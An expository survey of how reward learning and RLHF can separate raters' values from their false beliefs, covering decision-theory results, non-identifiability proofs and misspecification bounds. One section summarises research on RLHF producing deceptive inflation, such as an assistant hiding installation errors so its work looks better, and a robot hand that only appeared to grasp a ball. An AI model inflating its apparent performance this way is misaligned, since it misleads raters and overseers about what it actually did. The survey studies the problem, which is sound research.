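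The choice of currency can cause the same problem. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) adapts an example from earlier work in which two currencies trade one for one in one state and two to one in the other. Bets in one currency seem to show that a person gives the first state a probability of 1/2, while bets in the other seem to show 1/3, even though the person's opinion is the same throughout. The two currencies can't both keep a constant value across states, and the bets don't show which, if either, to treat as stable.

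Raters' choices have a similar structure. Suppose a rater prefers answers that send people with sudden headaches to hospital. The rater might think that 1% of them have a bleed in the brain and that missing one is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Or the rater might think that 10% have a bleed and that missing one is about 91 times as bad. If the utility scales for bleed and no bleed are 1,000 and 1 in the first case and 100 and 1.1 in the second, multiplying each by its probability gives 10 for a bleed and 0.99 for no bleed in both cases. Both explanations therefore predict the same choices, and a reward model can fit those choices perfectly without showing whether the rater has misjudged the probability of a bleed.

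### Ways around the problem

Some economists are content with the products of probability and utility, which are enough to predict much behaviour. They would also be enough for a reward model that only had to predict labels. But to correct a rater's false belief, a developer has to separate the belief from the value.

Savage replied that outcomes should be described more fully. "$50" would become "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and no outcome's value would then depend on the state. Baccelli objects that the theory must then include impossible acts, such as one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails. Describing outcomes this way also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists routinely find it useful to assume that falling ill changes how much money is worth to a person.

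Drèze found a more surprising way out for people who can influence the state, such as an archer betting on whether the next arrow will hit. Suppose a person's efforts leave the chances of two states at 0.5 and 0.5 under one bet but move them to 0.8 and 0.2 under another. A rival account of this person multiplies the probability of one state by a and of the other by b, and divides the utilities by the same numbers. Its probabilities have to add up to 1 under both bets:

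0.5a + 0.5b = 1 and 0.8a + 0.2b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so there is no rival account. The first equation alone has infinitely many solutions, including a = 1.6 and b = 0.4, which gives the confident Mr Smith. Baccelli proves a general version, which requires as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. Mr Smith doesn't meet this requirement, because he can't influence anything from the waiting room. The proof also assumes that exerting influence doesn't itself make the person worse off, and that the worth of an outcome in a given state doesn't depend on which bet the person took.

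Baccelli shows that the same mathematics sometimes applies to people who have no influence over the chances but who break expected utility theory in a systematic way. A very cautious person might hold several sets of probabilities and judge each act by whichever set makes it look worst. They choose as if the chances changed with the act, which can be enough to identify all the sets. But the sets reflect the person's dislike of uncertainty as well as their beliefs, so the separation is still incomplete.

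Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, who also discuss the problem in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, instead propose asking a person about imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities, such as a 30% chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded" against a 70% chance of "$80 and it has failed". Because the answers don't depend on the person's own beliefs, they reveal the utilities. Dividing those utilities out of ordinary choices leaves the beliefs. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) gives a more general form of the result, in which the person has one set of preferences over acts and another over lotteries of this kind, and the two agree within each state. But nobody can choose between having one set of beliefs and another. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices.

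This is less of a problem for AI developers than for economists, whose official method is to infer everything from choices. Developers can ask raters how likely they think a bleed is. The answers may be careless or insincere, but they provide a kind of evidence that comparison labels don't. The result therefore counts most against designs that learn only from choices.

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory leaves a similar freedom without anyone having to drop an assumption. In this theory a person assigns both a probability and a desirability to propositions, and the desirability of a proposition is a weighted average over the ways it could be true. If we set the desirability of a certain truth at 0, the same preferences also fit

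prob′(X) = prob(X) × (1 + c × des(X)), with des′(X) = des(X) / (1 + c × des(X))

for any c that keeps the brackets positive. Suppose a job applicant gives success and failure a probability of 0.5 each, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. With c = 0.5, success has a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 2/3, and failure has 0.25 and −2. The applicant's preferences are the same either way. Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics for the theory, and *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* distinguishes the cases in which probability is unique from those in which such rescalings are possible. According to *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, unbounded utility or direct judgements of which event is likelier would restore uniqueness. If desirabilities run without limit in both directions, for instance, any c other than 0 makes some probability negative. The freedom is narrower than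 in Savage's framework, since two equally desirable propositions keep their relative probabilities.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

These theories assume that people are consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allow for people who reason badly, and ask what an observer could learn from a record of what such a person would do in every situation. They call this record the person's policy, π. They assume that a reward function R represents what the person wants and that a *planner* p turns it into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, good and bad, and they list false beliefs among the failings it has to cover, along with forgetfulness and short-sighted planning. Separating R from p therefore includes separating what people want from what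 they wrongly believe.

In their poker example, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call fits two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand, each paired with a different belief about who will win.

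Watching Alice play other hands might settle that case, but it wouldn't help in general. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line. Choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. They then describe three pairs that fit any person at all:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair amounts to |
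|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces π regardless | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing and acts this way anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly this behaviour |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person hates this behaviour and always gets it wrong |

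A machine that can't narrow down the reward function also can't be sure of serving it well. Regret is the reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy π the machine might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Suppose a machine has to choose between A and B, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If it picks A, it may get −1 when B would have given 1. That is a regret of 2, the worst possible. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no policy can guarantee less than that.

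Having the learner prefer simple explanations, as scientists do, makes little difference here, although it usually weakens results like this one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so a program for any pair that fits the policy needs only a short addition to produce the policy. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table needs only a few more lines of code than the policy, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

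An account of a real person has to include more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number influences what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes realistic accounts longer than the absurd ones, though they state it only as a conjecture. Their most damaging result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function in any realistic account leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer, so simplicity doesn't favour what a person wants over its exact opposite.

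These results assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make the realistic account the shortest. The method still fails if running time is counted as well as program length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that someone could build other absurd pairs that meet this requirement.

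### How much realistic assumptions help

People nevertheless infer each other's aims all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share assumptions, not drawn from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough.

Two accounts that predict the same behaviour everywhere keep the same relative odds however much behaviour the observer sees. If an observer starts out assuming odds of 1,000 to 1 against the idea that Alice hates everything she does, the odds will still be 1,000 to 1 after a lifetime of watching her. The theorem allows such a starting point, and a realistic prior makes the three absurd pairs unlikely enough to ignore in practice.

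An assumption about how people choose can also make further data useful. An observer who assumes that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want can learn a lot about someone who asks for antibiotics by offering them a sugar pill. Researchers have proved that specific assumptions of this kind make it possible to infer a person's values even when the person is mistaken, although wrong assumptions can give wrong answers.

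The same arithmetic applies to plausible accounts. Suppose an observer thinks it three times as likely that a smoker underestimates the risk of cancer as that the smoker knows the risk and accepts it. If both accounts predict everything the smoker does and says, the odds will stay at 3 to 1 however long the observer watches. Asking the smoker helps only if the observer assumes that the answer is sincere, because the smoker's answers are also part of the policy that both accounts predict.

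The shared assumptions also vary more from person to person than everyday life suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices in a standard puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even when people agree about someone's motives, they may all be making the same mistake.

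A language model trained on human writing has presumably absorbed many of these assumptions, so it is much better placed to infer values from choices than a learner with only a preference for simple explanations. Its conclusions about what people value then depend on its beliefs about human psychology. Those beliefs may be good enough in ordinary cases. They are least reliable when people disagree about whether someone is mistaken or just has unusual tastes, which is also when a developer would most want to distinguish values from mistakes.

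### Agreement for opposite reasons

Developers train reward models on many people's judgments, but individual errors may not cancel out, and a preference that everyone shares may still be unsafe to adopt. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives a reason for this doubt. The Pareto principle says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin calls unanimity *spurious* when people share a preference but not the reasons for it, and argues that such unanimity gives society no reason to adopt the preference.

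The example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some of the poorer country's people want their old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to sweep it away. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everybody wants the bridge. Suppose that Ana and Ben represent the two groups, and that not building it is worth 0 to each. Ana thinks a little extra comfort would only prolong the old ways:

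| Person | Chance that the bridge transforms the country | Worth if it does | Worth if it only adds convenience | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 4 | −10 | 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 |
| Ben | 0.2 | −10 | 4 | 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 |

Ana and Ben both vote for the bridge. If it brings a transformation, Ana gains 4 and Ben loses 10. If it doesn't, Ben gains 4 and Ana loses 10. Ana therefore supports the bridge only if she thinks a transformation is more than about 71% likely, and Ben only if he thinks it is less than about 29% likely, so they could never both support it if they agreed on the chances.

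Adding up their gains and losses assumes that Ana's units are comparable to Ben's, which many economists would dispute. Mongin's argument doesn't need that assumption. It holds that an observer who judges on society's behalf needs reasons, and that a preference alone isn't a reason. If people's reasons conflict, the observer has no basis for a judgment. Mongin therefore claims only that the vote doesn't show the bridge to be a good idea, not that the bridge is a bad one.

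In Savage's framework, two people can favor the same bet for opposite reasons whenever they have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders. Savage's axioms imply that one can divide events as finely as one likes, so there is always an event that one person thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. Both can then favor a bet on that event, because each thinks the outcome they prefer is more likely. Mongin shows there are infinitely many such bets.

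Spurious unanimity also underlies a well-known impossibility theorem. Suppose an observer wants a single probability function and a single utility function for the whole group, while respecting every unanimous preference. If the members differ enough in both beliefs and values, the observer can do this only by adopting one member's beliefs or values, and can't do it at all under the stronger version of the Pareto principle. The contradiction disappears if the observer respects unanimity only when the members agree about both the facts and the values.

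Even that restriction isn't safe, because shared beliefs can also mislead. Mongin describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back without telling the other. Each then estimates whether the total number of white balls drawn is odd or even. If 10% of the balls are white, someone who has drawn a white ball will be 90% sure that the total is odd, since the other person probably drew a black one. If both are 90% sure that it is odd, both must have drawn white balls, so the total is two, which is even. An observer who averages their opinions would therefore be 90% sure of something false. The problem goes away if the two can tell each other what they drew, but raters usually work separately.

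### A machine for people who disagree about the facts

One reply to Mongin is that people often make deals for opposite reasons. Someone sells a share because they expect its price to fall, someone else buys it because they expect the price to rise, and few people think the authorities should cancel the sale. A machine that ignored such agreements would sometimes leave everyone worse off in their own judgment.

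Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what it would take to honour them. Two parties, who might be states or a couple buying a household robot, want one machine to act for both. They have different utilities and different beliefs. The machine's policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. The obvious proposal, based on a theorem by John Harsanyi, is to give each party a fixed weight and maximise the weighted sum of their utilities. Critch proves that when beliefs differ, the machine must instead choose the action that maximises

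w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂]

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(o) is the probability that party 1's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed, given what it has done, and E₁[U₁] is the utility that party 1 would now expect. The terms for party 2 work in the same way. So the machine judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and gives more and more weight to whichever party predicted its observations better.

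Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, but no fixed weights on their utilities would produce it. Under Critch's rule with equal starting weights, seeing red changes the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so giving Alice the cake scores 27 and splitting it scores 20. The proof works because any Pareto optimal policy is the best policy for an imaginary agent who is unsure whether Alice's beliefs and utilities are correct or Bob's. As that agent learns which beliefs fit the world,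 it shifts toward the utilities paired with them.

Independent change fails here because seeing the colour of a cake changes whose wishes the machine serves, even though the colour has nothing to do with how much anyone's hunger matters. The machine Alice and Bob share mixes values with beliefs even if each of them keeps their own separate. Critch suggests that for someone who worked like this, the shift might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question. The effect disappears only if the parties have the same beliefs, in which case Harsanyi's fixed weights are correct.

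It can also have harsh results. If a machine of this kind builds Ana and Ben's bridge and the country is transformed, Ana's weight becomes four times Ben's, because she gave that outcome a probability of 0.8 and he gave it 0.2. Ben accepted those terms only because he was wrong about the bridge, and he has now lost the way of life he valued and has less say in what the machine does next.

The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch points out that this is unrealistic if Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, since she would want to learn from him before settling the terms. Parties might also misstate their beliefs to get a better deal. And Pareto optimality is a weak standard, since even a machine that cared only about Alice would meet it.

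### Reward models trained on many raters

Critch's theorem doesn't directly apply to RLHF, because raters don't bargain over a shared machine or know each other's beliefs. But a reward model trained in the usual way gives each answer a single score, whoever the raters were, which has odd consequences when raters agree for opposite reasons.

Suppose half the raters are like Ana and half like Ben, and that they choose between answers as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Each rater picks an answer that recommends the bridge over one that advises against it about 77% of the time, so the reward model learns to score the recommendation 1.2 points higher. Suppose the developers also ask the raters to compare having no bridge with a bridge that definitely transforms the country. Ana nearly always picks the bridge and Ben almost never does. Together they pick it about 49% of the time, so the reward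 model scores it about 0.04 below no bridge. The result is the same for a bridge that definitely adds only convenience.

So the reward model scores the bridge well above no bridge, but scores both of the things the bridge could lead to slightly below no bridge. No single set of beliefs and values could produce these scores, since an expected utility always lies between the utilities of the possible outcomes. Adding more raters of the same two kinds wouldn't change this. A system trained on this reward model might recommend the bridge in a short answer and advise against it in a longer one that says where the bridge will lead.

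High agreement among raters doesn't rule this out, because Ana and Ben agree perfectly about the proposal. Developers also can't fix the problem afterwards by giving more weight to raters who turned out to be right, because a comparison label doesn't record what the rater expected. They would need to know who gave each label and to have asked for predictions at the time. With that information, they might prefer to use the best forecasts for the facts but keep everyone's weight on values fixed, unlike Critch's machine, which also gives better forecasters more say over what is good. That would give up some deals that raters would have welcomed in advance, but it would stop evidence about bridges from changing how much each rater's values count. With equal weights for Ana and Ben, the bridge scores −6 whichever of them is right about its effects.

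## Proofs and simulations in which values are recovered from mistaken people

The planner–reward theorem allows any connection between what people want and what they do. A learner with a more specific account of how people choose can, in some settings, recover a person's values even when the person is wrong about the world and the learner doesn't know what the mistake is.

### Three ways to score a clip

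Marklund and Van Roy consider people who compare clips of an agent's behaviour. A clip is a partial trajectory, meaning a sequence of states s and actions a that stops after T steps, often before the agent has finished its task. To learn from the comparisons, a developer needs a formula for the score that a person gives to each clip:

| Score | Formula | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) | Reward within the clip |
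| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q\*(s_t, a_t) − V\*(s_t)] | How far each action falls short of the best one available |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) | Reward within the clip, plus the reward the person expects afterwards |

The sums run over the steps from 0 to T − 1. V\*(s) is the total future reward from state s if the agent acts optimally, and Q\*(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first and then acts optimally. The V in the bootstrapped return is the person's estimate, which can be wrong.

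Their treasure grid shows how the scores differ. Suppose the grid is a single row of seven cells, with the robot in cell 2 and the treasure in cell 7. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the treasure adds 10. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to cell 1. In clip B, it takes two steps right, to cell 4. An informed person knows cell 1 is a dead end, while a mistaken person thinks a robot that steps left from cell 1 reappears in cell 7.

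| Person | Partial return of A and B | Expected afterwards | Bootstrapped return of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | −1 and −2 | 4 and 7 | 3 and 5 |
| Mistaken | −1 and −2 | 9 and 7 | 8 and 5 |

Partial return favours A for both people because A is shorter, so it can't explain why the informed person picks B. Bootstrapped return and cumulative advantage both explain the two people's choices. Cumulative advantage is −2 for A and 0 for B for the informed person, and 0 for A and −3 for B for the mistaken one.

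The two formulas give different results when a learner infers reward from the choices. An advantage depends on both reward and expectations, so to extract the reward, the learner has to supply a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. If it supplies the true one, it can explain the mistaken person's high rating of a move left from cell 1 only by treating the left edge as valuable in itself, and a robot trained on that conclusion would push against the left wall forever.

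A learner that uses bootstrapped return estimates V along with r instead of supplying a transition function. It can distinguish the two because V cancels when both clips end in the same place. For example, one clip might show the robot going from cell 2 to cell 1 and back, and another might show it going to cell 3 and back. Both carry a penalty of 2 and end in cell 2, so the mistaken person is indifferent between them. Cell 1 therefore has no appeal in itself, and the preference for clip A must come from what the person expects to happen next.

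### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general if people satisfy two axioms. Both concern lotteries over infinite trajectories, which are probability distributions over complete futures.

- **Reward representation.** Some reward function r ranks these lotteries as the person does. The person weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the difference in their expected discounted rewards is at least 0 in the limit as γ approaches 1.
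- **Alignment.** The person has in mind some policy π and transition function P that describe how events continue after a clip. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that begins with that clip and continues according to π and P.

π and P need not be accurate. The only restriction is that, in the future the person imagines, how often each state occurs in the long run doesn't depend on the starting state.

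According to the theorem, some pair (r, V) then reproduces all the person's choices between clips, and in every such pair, r ranks complete futures as the person does. A learner that fits the choices perfectly therefore can't end up with the wrong values. The proof uses the reward function r(s, a) − r̄, where r̄ is the long-run average reward the person expects. The person's mistaken beliefs can change r̄, but this shifts every reward by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of infinite futures unchanged.

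To find out how much data a learner needs, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One of them wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Each chose between short random clips with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The learner recovered the same reward function from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 choices, or 600 per cell, to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These choices excluded pairs of clips ending in the same cell, which make learning easier. When the experimenters made expectations about the future larger relative to the rewards, learning slowed considerably, and pairs with a common ending helped most.

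### Where real raters depart from the axioms

The antibiotic label shows what a developer would have to change to use this result with a language model. A rater who reads medical advice never sees the patient, so the clip ends before anything the rater cares about happens. The rater's views about recovery are all in V, and the developer cannot learn r from such labels, however many they collect.

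Suppose the developer instead shows raters two finished cases. One patient took the antibiotic and recovered within a week, and the other rested and recovered within a week. The mistaken rater values the antibiotic case at 8, because of the side effects, and the rest case at 10. The rater who likes taking medicine values them at 12 and 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the mistaken rater picks the antibiotic case about 12% of the time, and the other rater picks it about 88% of the time. The developer could never tell these raters apart using the original question, but can do so with a handful of answers to this one. The approach is harder to use when outcomes take years to arrive, or when the rater can't tell from the record whether things went well.

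Other assumptions are doubtful too. A rater who thinks that the wrong drug could kill a patient believes that some steps have permanent effects, which the alignment axiom excludes. The person in the theorem also sees every state that matters to them and doesn't revise their picture of the world while watching, whereas a rater may learn from the answers they are comparing.

The theorem also depends on which score people use. If they use partial return, a learner that assumes bootstrapped return still succeeds, since it can set V to 0 everywhere. But if they use cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, none of the three formulas recovers their reward function. Someone who asks "was that a sensible move?" is judging by something like advantage, while someone who asks "how well is this going?" is judging by something closer to bootstrapped return. A developer may therefore get values from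 answers to the second question, but a mixture of values and mistakes from answers to the first.

Learners that assume partial return can rank a worse action above a better one if people use bootstrapped return and clips of the worse action often happen to end in promising states. This can happen even when the people's expectations are correct.

### People who see only part of what happened

Raters can also be wrong about what a system has already done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a 2017 experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand. The raters sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball.

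Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, identify conditions under which RLHF with such raters is guaranteed to produce *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification*, or both. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its performance look better than it is. An assistant that installs software might hide its error messages, for example. In overjustification, the system takes extra steps to make a good impression. The same assistant might waste time printing reassuring details.

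They then suppose that the learner knows what raters can see and what they conclude from it. In some cases, the feedback determines the return function (the total worth of each trajectory) up to an added constant. In other realistic cases, the return function remains ambiguous no matter how much feedback the learner collects.

Suppose a clean installation log leads a rater to think that there is an 80% chance that the installation worked and a 20% chance that it failed silently. If G is the return function, the rater's score for the log is

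0.8 × G(worked) + 0.2 × G(failed silently)

A score of 6 fits returns of 10 for success and −10 for silent failure, but it also fits returns of 7.5 and 0. If the rater gives another run a 10 after watching the program open correctly, the return for silent failure must be −10. The learner thus infers how bad a silent failure is without the rater ever knowingly seeing one.

But the learner needs the correct figure for the rater's confidence. If the rater is actually 90% confident, not 80%, that a clean log means success, the log gets a score of 8. A learner that still uses 80% will calculate that silent failures are worth 0, and a system trained on that value has no reason to avoid them.

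### Modelling what raters believe

Lang and Forré doubt that people form probabilities over whole sequences of events. In their model, people think about features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or valid. Three functions describe the rater:

- λ(ξ) gives the strength of each feature in what really happened, ξ.
- The feature belief function ε(o) gives the strength that the rater believes each feature has after seeing the observation o.
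- R gives the worth of each feature to the rater.

The true return multiplies the real features by their worth, and the observation return function, which represents the rater's feedback, does the same with the believed features:

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω) × R(ω)

G_O(o) = Σ ε(o)(ω) × R(ω)

where ω ranges over the features. The rater's values appear in both formulas, but the rater's mistakes appear only in ε. A learner that knows λ and ε can look for an R that explains the feedback and then apply it to what really happened.

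A learner may need only a little data to recover a person's values. In one example, a child called Alice scores four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. The learner is given how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moralising each story contains. By solving four equations, it can calculate that Alice values these features at −2, 2, 1 and −1.

In another example, a rater scores four code samples and believes that none has a security vulnerability, although one does. The scores are consistent with any attitude to vulnerabilities, including liking them. Lang and Forré then add a fifth sample with a vulnerability that the rater notices, which removes the ambiguity.

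To see how, suppose the rater values valid code at 3 and a vulnerability at −5. Two samples are valid and vulnerable, but the rater notices the problem in only one:

| Sample | What the rater believes | Rater's score | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability noticed | Valid and vulnerable | −2 | −2 |
| Vulnerability missed | Valid | 3 | −2 |

The rater's mistake does no harm as long as the learner knows about it. A learner that knows which vulnerability the rater missed subtracts 3 from −2 and gets the correct value for a vulnerability, −5. Suppose another learner knows that both samples are vulnerable but wrongly assumes that the rater knows it too, and has learned from other samples that validity is worth 3. It therefore values a vulnerability at −2.5, the best compromise between the two scores, which is half as bad as the rater thinks a vulnerability is.

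Lang and Forré prove that the learner can recover the true return function whenever the feature strengths of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the feature beliefs that the rater has had. If this condition fails, the ambiguity consists of all the changes to R that leave every score the same but alter the return of some trajectory. Other information about the rater's values can reduce this ambiguity. With only three stories, for instance, the learner could still infer Alice's tastes if it were also given the fact that her feelings about scariness and moralising were equal and opposite.

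The hard part is obtaining λ and ε. A belief model with a single feature, "goodness", can represent any rater, but it doesn't help, because a developer who knew how much goodness each trajectory really contained would already have the return function. A useful belief model therefore needs features that people can identify without first deciding what is good.

Lang and Forré show that the developer doesn't need the rater's exact features. A model is enough if it can represent every combination of returns and scores that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large language model, hoping that simple sums of those representations can reproduce people's concepts and beliefs. They report no experiment with this. A model flexible enough to cover more possible raters may also leave more of their values undetermined.

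*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* concerns mistakes by the learner instead of the rater. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) suppose that the learner can't see the true state and estimates it with an imperfect model of how the world changes. Their upper bound on the error in the learned reward has three parts: error from the limited number of comparisons, error from the faulty model, and bias from a technique that stabilizes the estimate. More comparisons shrink only the first part, so a developer who keeps the same faulty model could collect any number of labels and still have the wrong reward function.

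Their guarantee also requires the world to forget its past quickly. They measure this with

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

where κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-step probabilities from any two hidden states under the same action, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observations that any two hidden states produce. If κ_Φ is 0.5, then κ_P has to exceed 0.6. A hidden state that never changes has a κ_P of 0, and the condition then fails whatever κ_Φ is. Zolnouri and Cayci mention a user's beliefs and goals as examples of hidden states, but many of these last for a whole conversation or much longer.

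### Inferring beliefs and goals together

A learner that isn't told what people believe can try to infer it from what they do. Cognitive scientists were working on this before RLHF became common. In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described people's understanding of one another as inverse planning, in which an observer works out what beliefs and goals would make an action sensible. In *AutoToM* (2025), Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that models of this type can reproduce human judgements about other people's minds in simple settings.

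For a belief b, a goal g, an action a and a situation s, the calculation is roughly

P(b, g | a, s) ∝ P(a | b, g) × P(b | s) × P(g)

Suppose Lena keeps tea in the left cupboard and coffee in the right one, and a flatmate swaps them overnight. She is equally likely to want either drink, and 95% of the time she opens the cupboard where she expects to find the drink she wants. In the morning she opens the left cupboard. An observer who assumes she knows about the swap will be 95% sure she wants coffee. An observer who thinks there is only a 10% chance she knows will be 86% sure she wants tea.

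The second conclusion is much more sensible, but it depends on what the observer knows about Lena's evidence. If the observer thinks there is an even chance that she saw the swap, her opening the left cupboard gives no evidence about whether she wants tea or coffee. The method relies on an added assumption about where beliefs come from, and it works best when the observer knows what the person has seen.

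Machine learning researchers applied similar ideas to people who misunderstand how their actions affect the world. In 2018, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine developed a way to infer these mistaken beliefs from behaviour. According to Marklund and Van Roy, Ze Gong and Yu Zhang showed in 2020 that a learner can infer the wrong reward function from people's ratings of trajectories unless it accounts for their inaccurate beliefs.

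These methods usually needed researchers to list the possible beliefs and goals by hand. Zhang and colleagues automated that step. Their system uses a language model to propose what someone might believe or want and to estimate each probability in the calculation. If the result is too uncertain, the system adds more mental states or looks at earlier events. In 2025 it had the best results on several benchmarks that test reasoning about other minds. Automating this step makes joint inference practical in many more situations, but it also makes the inferred values depend on the language model's beliefs about people.

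### How wrong the model of the person can be

All these methods need some account of how a person's values lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask what happens if that account is slightly wrong. They treat it as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the behaviour it would produce. If a different function g produces the person's actual behaviour, then f is *misspecified*. Given the true reward function R\*, the learner sees g(R\*) and settles on some R_h for which

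f(R_h) = g(R\*)

They measure the distance between R_h and R\* on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means the rankings are exactly opposite. One would expect a distance of 0.5 between two unrelated reward functions.

They prove that for any model f in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small error about behaviour can produce a distance as close to 1 as one likes. For example, under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee picks tea 50.25% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

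This reversal does little damage, because the person hardly cares which drink they get. Excluding tiny reward functions doesn't remove the problem, since a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out when policies are compared. The part that affects the choice is still tiny in these cases, so the theorem is more worrying for someone who wants to know exactly what a person values than for someone who wants to avoid large losses to that person.

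Skalse and Abate's result about transition functions bears more directly on false beliefs. They prove that if the person acts on one transition function and the learner assumes another, the learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, however small the difference between the two functions. The result covers all the standard models of behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning.

Two raters show how this happens. Nina and Omar both believe that an antibiotic gives a 0.9 chance of recovery, and both value resting at 5. They differ in how much they care about the outcome:

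| Rater | Worth of recovery after the antibiotic | Worth of continued illness after it | Expected worth at 0.9 | Expected worth at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 10 | 0 | 9 | 8.9 |
| Omar | 60 | −450 | 9 | 3.9 |

Nina and Omar make the same choices, so the learner gives them the same reward function. But if the true chance is 0.89, the antibiotic is better for Nina and resting is better for Omar. A learner that assumes both know the true chance will be wrong about at least one of them.

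With an error of only 0.01 in the probability, a reversal requires Omar to care more than 40 times as much about the outcome as Nina does. A learner that considers such extreme values unlikely will usually do better than one would expect from the theorem. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyze the worst case and that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the negative results, provided that the true one remains among them. But real people's false beliefs are often much further from the truth. If Omar believes the chance is 0.9 and it is really 0.6, he need only value recovery at 11 and continued illness at −9 for a reversal. He would still value the antibiotic at 9, but its true expected worth to him would be 3, compared with 6 for Nina. A learner has no obvious reason to exclude such ordinary values.

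They prove a similar result for the discount factor. An extra reward of 90 now and a loss of 100 one step later cancel out if γ is 0.9, but not if γ is 0.91. If both amounts are scaled up enough, the remainder can outweigh everything else the person cares about.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can be wrong about how noisy a person's choices are and still rank policies correctly, at least under a common model of noisy choice. This error changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not their order, whereas a false belief can change the order.

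Some evidence also suggests that better models of people help in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites 2021 experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which confirmed that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also found that the errors became smaller as the model improved. Attempts to learn the model from data have been less encouraging, and Rohin Shah and colleagues reported serious practical difficulties with that approach in 2019.

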